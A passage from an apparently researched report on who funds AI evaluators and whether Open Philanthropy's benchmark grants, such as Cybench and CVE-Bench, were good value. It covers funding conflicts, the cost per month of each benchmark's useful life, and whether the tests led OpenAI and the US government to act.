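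METR bans gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. This blocks the most direct way for people with ties to those companies to fund it, but may leave others open. METR accepts money from pooled funds, and an employee who gives to a pool and lets its managers choose the recipients has not directed a gift to METR. The ban also does not seem to cover former employees or outside investors.

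### Governments and legally required audits

Governments already pay some evaluators, including METR. Governments have no stake in their grantees' reputations, but they do have policies to defend. A ministry courting AI companies may not welcome a report that their models are dangerous, and one that wants strict rules may accept such a report too readily. Berger also told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep staff. Paying outside groups could avoid that problem, though a new government can cancel the contracts.

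| Source of money | What the payer may want | Who usually chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer, under a contract | Low scores on risk tests and high scores on capability tests | The developer |
| Foundation | Results that fit its view of AI, or that spare companies its staff or donors are close to | The foundation |
| Government | Results that fit its policy | A public agency |
| Audit required by law | Depends on who pays | Depends on the law |

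An Illinois law on AI audits applies from 2028, but it is unconfirmed who will choose or pay the auditors. Companies normally pay for legally required audits, such as those of their financial accounts. If AI developers do the same, the law would make developer funding normal for this work, and rejecting every auditor paid by a developer would rule out most auditors.

A legal duty to be evaluated prevents a developer that dislikes a harsh report from going without an evaluator. If the developer chooses its own auditor, though, it can still hire a more lenient one the next year, so the auditor in the example would still risk $150,000. If a public body assigned the auditors, the developer's opinion would not affect renewal, and the auditor's expected cost of a harsh report would fall to zero even though the developer still paid. Who chooses the evaluator may therefore matter more than who pays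 it. A state could also collect a fee from every developer and pay the auditors itself.

The same question applies to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer. Anthropic committed to hosting them in September 2026, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Who will pay them is unconfirmed and may differ between groups. METR's donors would presumably pay for any experts it supplied, while Apollo Research would normally charge the developer.

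Under either arrangement, the developer would still control the building, the computers and the unreleased models. Even an embedded evaluator paid entirely by a foundation could lose its access the day after a critical report, unless the agreement fixed how long it could stay and let it publish without the developer's approval.

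## Was this a good use of the money?

The case that the money was well spent is strongest for the cybersecurity grants. OpenAI used CVE-Bench, one of the resulting tests, to assess its models' hacking ability. In February 2026, it treated a model as highly capable of hacking for the first time and added safeguards. No similar effect has been confirmed for the benchmarks of office work, research or biology. Critics argue that better tests speed up AI, that the grants were expensive, and that testing displaced research on making AI safe.

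### Do better tests speed up AI?

Cotra thought the grants' benefits would outweigh their harms. Before the first call opened in 2023, she wrote that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner, because measurements can reveal commercial uses, attract investment, and help researchers find out faster which designs and training methods work. But if AI was progressing quickly, she thought good measurements would convince people of it and let companies and governments tie precautions to a model's abilities.

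Her husband, Paul Christiano, argued more generally in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023) that sharing tasks, test results and even small improvements in agent design significantly reduces the risk from powerful AI, although it may also increase investment. He also thought agents built from LLMs were a comparatively safe kind of AI because they work in steps that people can read. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agreed that sharing was good overall but disagreed about agents. He expected developers to improve them by training them on whole tasks from start to finish, which would make their reasoning harder to check.

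Cotra then asked 47 senior people who worked full-time on reducing catastrophic risk from AI whether the planned call would do more good than harm. She was worried about the "unilateralist's curse". When many people could each start a project alone, the person who overrates it most is the most likely to start it, even if everyone else would advise against it.

Of the 30 people who answered, 11 were positive, 14 leaned positive, four did not know and one leaned negative. Their first instincts had been more mixed, with 16 in favour and 11 torn.

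Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of AI catastrophe, was among the four who had no idea. He saw a good chance that evaluations would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security. He thought even accurate evaluations might not help, because he knew of no workable plan for responding to any dangerous abilities they revealed. He preferred working toward hard limits on what developers may build. He could imagine evaluations helping to set and enforce such limits, but did not expect people to use them that way.

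Habryka leaned positive, but said his view depended on how much research on advanced agents the money would pay for. A $5 million training run on many game environments seemed bad to him, but he thought fine-tuning runs under $1 million were probably good on balance. The published call largely met his condition, since it did not pay for designing better agents, and none of the 21 traceable awards was for training a new model.

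The survey is decent evidence that Cotra did not act against the views of her field. Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and sceptics such as Soares. When she asked respondents which schools of thought she had missed, nobody named one.

The survey is much weaker evidence that the call was in fact beneficial. Cotra chose the respondents, and they all read her one-page summary of the risks and benefits. Some also had a stake in Open Philanthropy's goodwill. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, for example, lead organisations that have received large grants from it. Christiano was another respondent. Most of those who answered (25 of 30) rated their views as largely independent, but people who know each other and read the same arguments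 can easily make the same mistakes.

The call also covered both tests of dangerous abilities and tests of general real-world ability, which respondents might have judged differently. Jonathan Uesato was more confident about tests of dangerous abilities, because they are more clearly about safety and advance AI less directly. Open Philanthropy made a similar distinction when it restricted its 2025 call to catastrophic risks.

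The benchmark teams themselves accepted that their work might speed up AI, and some wanted it to. Siegel and colleagues hoped that CORE-Bench would "spur the development of future research agents". Zhang and colleagues conceded that publishing Cybench might hasten the arrival of stronger hacking agents. They published it anyway, for several reasons:

- The agents of 2024 could not do difficult hacking tasks.
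- Security professionals already use free tools that attackers can also use, and the benefits of those tools outweigh the harm.
- Other teams had published similar agents and tests, so one more would add little risk.
- Governments needed evidence on which to base regulation.

The first reason held for about 18 months, until models could solve nearly every Cybench task. The third is reasonable for any single team, but if every team relies on it, together they publish much more than any of them would have alone. Some researchers were more cautious. Before it published CVE-Bench, Daniel Kang's group had withheld the details of its earlier hacking agents.

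Experience since then suggests that the academic benchmarks mostly followed progress instead of causing it. Claude Code solved CORE-Bench, but it is a commercial product for programmers in general, and Anthropic had strong reasons to build it with or without the benchmark. However, benchmarks probably do influence which skills developers work on, as Xu and colleagues suspected was the case for coding. If so, a good bookkeeping benchmark could speed up the automation of bookkeeping.

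### Grants to people who build agents

A forum post in 2024 objected that two of the grants went to professors who were themselves advancing AI agents. One was Karthik Narasimhan of Princeton, who received about $1 million, according to Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* (2024). On LinkedIn, he described his goal as building intelligent agents that learn from experience and existing human knowledge. The other was Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon, who received $547,452 from Open Philanthropy. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, which develops an open-source coding agent.

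Open Philanthropy had expected this complaint. At its webinar on the call, a staff member said that teams would put some effort into building a capable agent, because otherwise a benchmark would understate what models could do, but that most of the effort should go into measurement.

One commenter defended the principle of the grants but was mildly sceptical of these two. They argued that a funder can reasonably pay for the useful part of someone's work even if another part is harmful. The money may end up subsidising the harmful part, especially when the funder cannot tell whether the promised work was done, but with benchmarks this is unusually easy to check. The commenter also thought that developers looking for a target would have used another benchmark if these had not existed. However, they suspected that most projects of this kind turn out underwhelming.

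The Carnegie Mellon grant produced a substantial benchmark, TheAgentCompany, so Open Philanthropy got what it paid for. The grant also benefited Neubig's collaborators somewhat by giving them a demanding public test for their own agent program, OpenHands, though any other developer can use the same test. The Princeton grant is harder to judge because the benchmark it paid for is unconfirmed.

### The cost of a month of measurement

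The same post questioned the size of the two grants, comparing them with the roughly $100,000 Epoch AI was offering for a six-month contract to lead its mathematics benchmark. At that rate, Narasimhan's grant would pay one project leader for more than five years. The commenter replied that the sums looked normal for academic research but "naively" a little high.

Whether a grant was good value also depends on how long the benchmark stays useful. A simple measure is the grant divided by the number of months from the benchmark's publication until the best models score close to the maximum. Cybench and CVE-Bench best suit this calculation because their grant sizes and later scores are both known.

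| | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $2,937,000 | $800,000 |
| Published | August 2024 | March 2025 |
| Best score close to the maximum | February 2026 | February 2026 |
| Useful life | 18 months | 11 months |
| Cost per month | About $163,000 | About $73,000 |

Cybench's end date comes from Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6. According to AI World, Anthropic called the benchmark saturated in that card and no longer useful for tracking progress. *Section 3*, a summary of a later Anthropic system card, gives scores of 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, though Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks. CVE-Bench's end date is less clear, because the 90% score that OpenAI reported left a little room for improvement.

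METR, which tests AI models, spent about $680,000 a month on all its work in 2024. Cybench cost roughly a quarter of that for each month it was useful.

These figures are rough, partly because the grants and benchmarks do not match exactly. The Stanford grant also paid for BountyBench and probably came after most of the work on Cybench. If only half of the grant is counted toward Cybench, the cost falls to about $82,000 a month. The CVE-Bench figure is probably too low, since the team had other funding.

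The price also looks high next to the direct cost of the tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that setting up CVE-Bench's 40 flaws took 200 to 960 hours in total. Even at $100 an hour, that comes to at most $96,000, about an eighth of the grant. The rest presumably paid for things the estimate excludes, such as choosing the flaws, building the grading program, testing agents and other research by the same group.

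Cost per month also doesn't reflect who used a benchmark. A month in which a government tests an unreleased model with it is far more useful than a month in which nobody does. A benchmark can still be useful after the best model reaches the top, because it can separate weaker models, including open ones that anyone can download and run without safeguards. The rise in scores is also useful information, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know how quickly agents were improving. Scores on one benchmark rose from 17.5% to 100% in 18 months.

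A saturated benchmark can also mislead. Epoch AI found that many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the released version of Mythos Preview were close to saturated. This helped hide how much better Mythos Preview was at developing working attacks. Someone who relied on those scores could have concluded that the two models were equally dangerous.

The end date also depends on which agent program the testers use. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published in December 2025, Sayash Kapoor of the Princeton group reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with the group's own agent program. With Claude Code it scored 78%, even before the team corrected its grading.

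CORE-Bench also shows how to make a grant last longer. The team had prepared a second set of papers, without disclosing which ones, to use once agents passed 80%. A reserve like this costs more at the start but much less than a new benchmark. If $200,000 of extra tasks had kept CVE-Bench useful for another six months, each extra month would have cost about $33,000, less than half the original rate.

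### Did testing crowd out work on making AI safe?

In late 2024, Thomas Barnes went through Open Philanthropy's grants database and counted $28 million in grants for technical AI safety that year, 68% of it for evaluation and benchmarking. That left about $9 million for everything else, including interpretability (research on what happens inside a model), robustness and teaching models human values. He found that funding for this other work had fallen by about 80% since its peak in 2022.

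Barnes worried that evaluations would help people understand very well when frightening systems appear, without stopping anyone from building them or leading anyone to act. He warned that his count of grants contained errors, because he had spent only a few hours on it and had classified most grants by their titles.

An Open Philanthropy staff member agreed with most of the analysis, including that much of the year's money had gone to the benchmark call. But they said the $28 million was a modest underestimate and not directly comparable with earlier years, because two months of the year remained and the website did not yet list some approved grants. Another commenter added that a different Open Philanthropy programme paid for training new safety researchers.

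The staff member also disputed the claim that evaluations lead to no action. Results that show what models can do and how fast they are improving can persuade people to spend money or effort on safeguards. On this view, evaluations increase support for safety research in the long run, even if they take money from it now.

Barnes's own figures suggest that evaluation explains only part of the fall. If $9 million was 20% of the 2022 level, Open Philanthropy spent about $45 million on other technical safety work that year. Moving all $19 million of the evaluation money to that work in 2024 would have reversed only about half of the $36 million drop. The drop must therefore have had other causes too, which might include a few unusually large grants in 2022 or a shortage of staff.

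Staff time may be the more serious constraint. An investigator has to assess every grant, and the benchmark call required judging many proposals from teams new to Open Philanthropy. Cotra's survey did not measure whether the call was the best use of her team, because she asked people to ignore what else the team could have done. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who supported the call, addressed the question anyway and put the chance that she had something better to do at about 50%.

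No later count using the same method has been confirmed, so it is unclear whether evaluation continued to receive two-thirds of the money. Open Philanthropy was still funding evaluation in 2025, with awards such as $3.4 million for Dawn Song's benchmark at Berkeley.

### Did a funded test change any decision?

The staff member's reply to Barnes depends on results that lead to safeguards, as did Open Philanthropy's case for its 2025 call.

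The best example is OpenAI, whose rules for dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, require extra safeguards for models with a "High" level of hacking skill. OpenAI judged that its programming model GPT-5.2-Codex was very capable but below that level. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI tested the model with capture-the-flag exercises, CVE-Bench and a "cyber range", a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish.

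OpenAI treated the next version, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" and activated the safeguards. A summary by OwnYourAI describes it as the first model to pass the thresholds on all three tests. If that is right, a benchmark that Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences paid for helped trigger those safeguards.

CVE-Bench's contribution may still have been small. It was one of three tests, and it is unconfirmed which of them GPT-5.2-Codex had failed. If that model had already passed CVE-Bench, the other two tests determined the result. OpenAI also said that it had no definitive evidence of "High" ability and was being cautious. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside assessment, supports this by reporting that GPT-5.3-Codex did well on narrow hacking tasks but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a harder test. An automatic threshold on a public benchmark therefore seems to have produced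 an early warning, which is what the grants were meant to make possible.

Anthropic's decisions are harder to connect to Cybench. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100%, so their scores cannot explain why Anthropic made Opus 4.6 generally available but restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders of computer systems. AI World reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in real software, including one that was 27 years old, and findings like these are a more likely reason for the restriction.

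The US government has also used funded tests. In 2025, its AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. CAISI probably used Cybench and CVE-Bench in that evaluation, since a NIST table from its later evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, includes scores for three DeepSeek models on both.

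| | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 73.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| CVE-Bench | 65.6% | 50.5% | 36.7% |

The government interpreted the results differently than the funders had intended. A low score on a risk benchmark means that a model is less dangerous in a criminal's hands, but in its comparison CAISI treated it as a sign that Chinese models were inferior. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the results showed why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted (Tom's Hardware, 2025). US senator Ted Budd (2026) cited the evaluation in support of CAISI's work in *CAISI Letter*. Both used the findings to argue for a position, and no rule or ban based on the two benchmarks has been confirmed.

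CAISI seems to have since stopped using CVE-Bench. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 listed a different hacking test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, on which GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 32%. OpenAI kept CVE-Bench for longer, and still listed it in the system card for GPT-5.4, alongside an open-ended version of LAB-Bench's questions on laboratory procedures. Those biology questions probably had little influence on safeguards by then, because OpenAI was already treating its recent models as "High" in biology.
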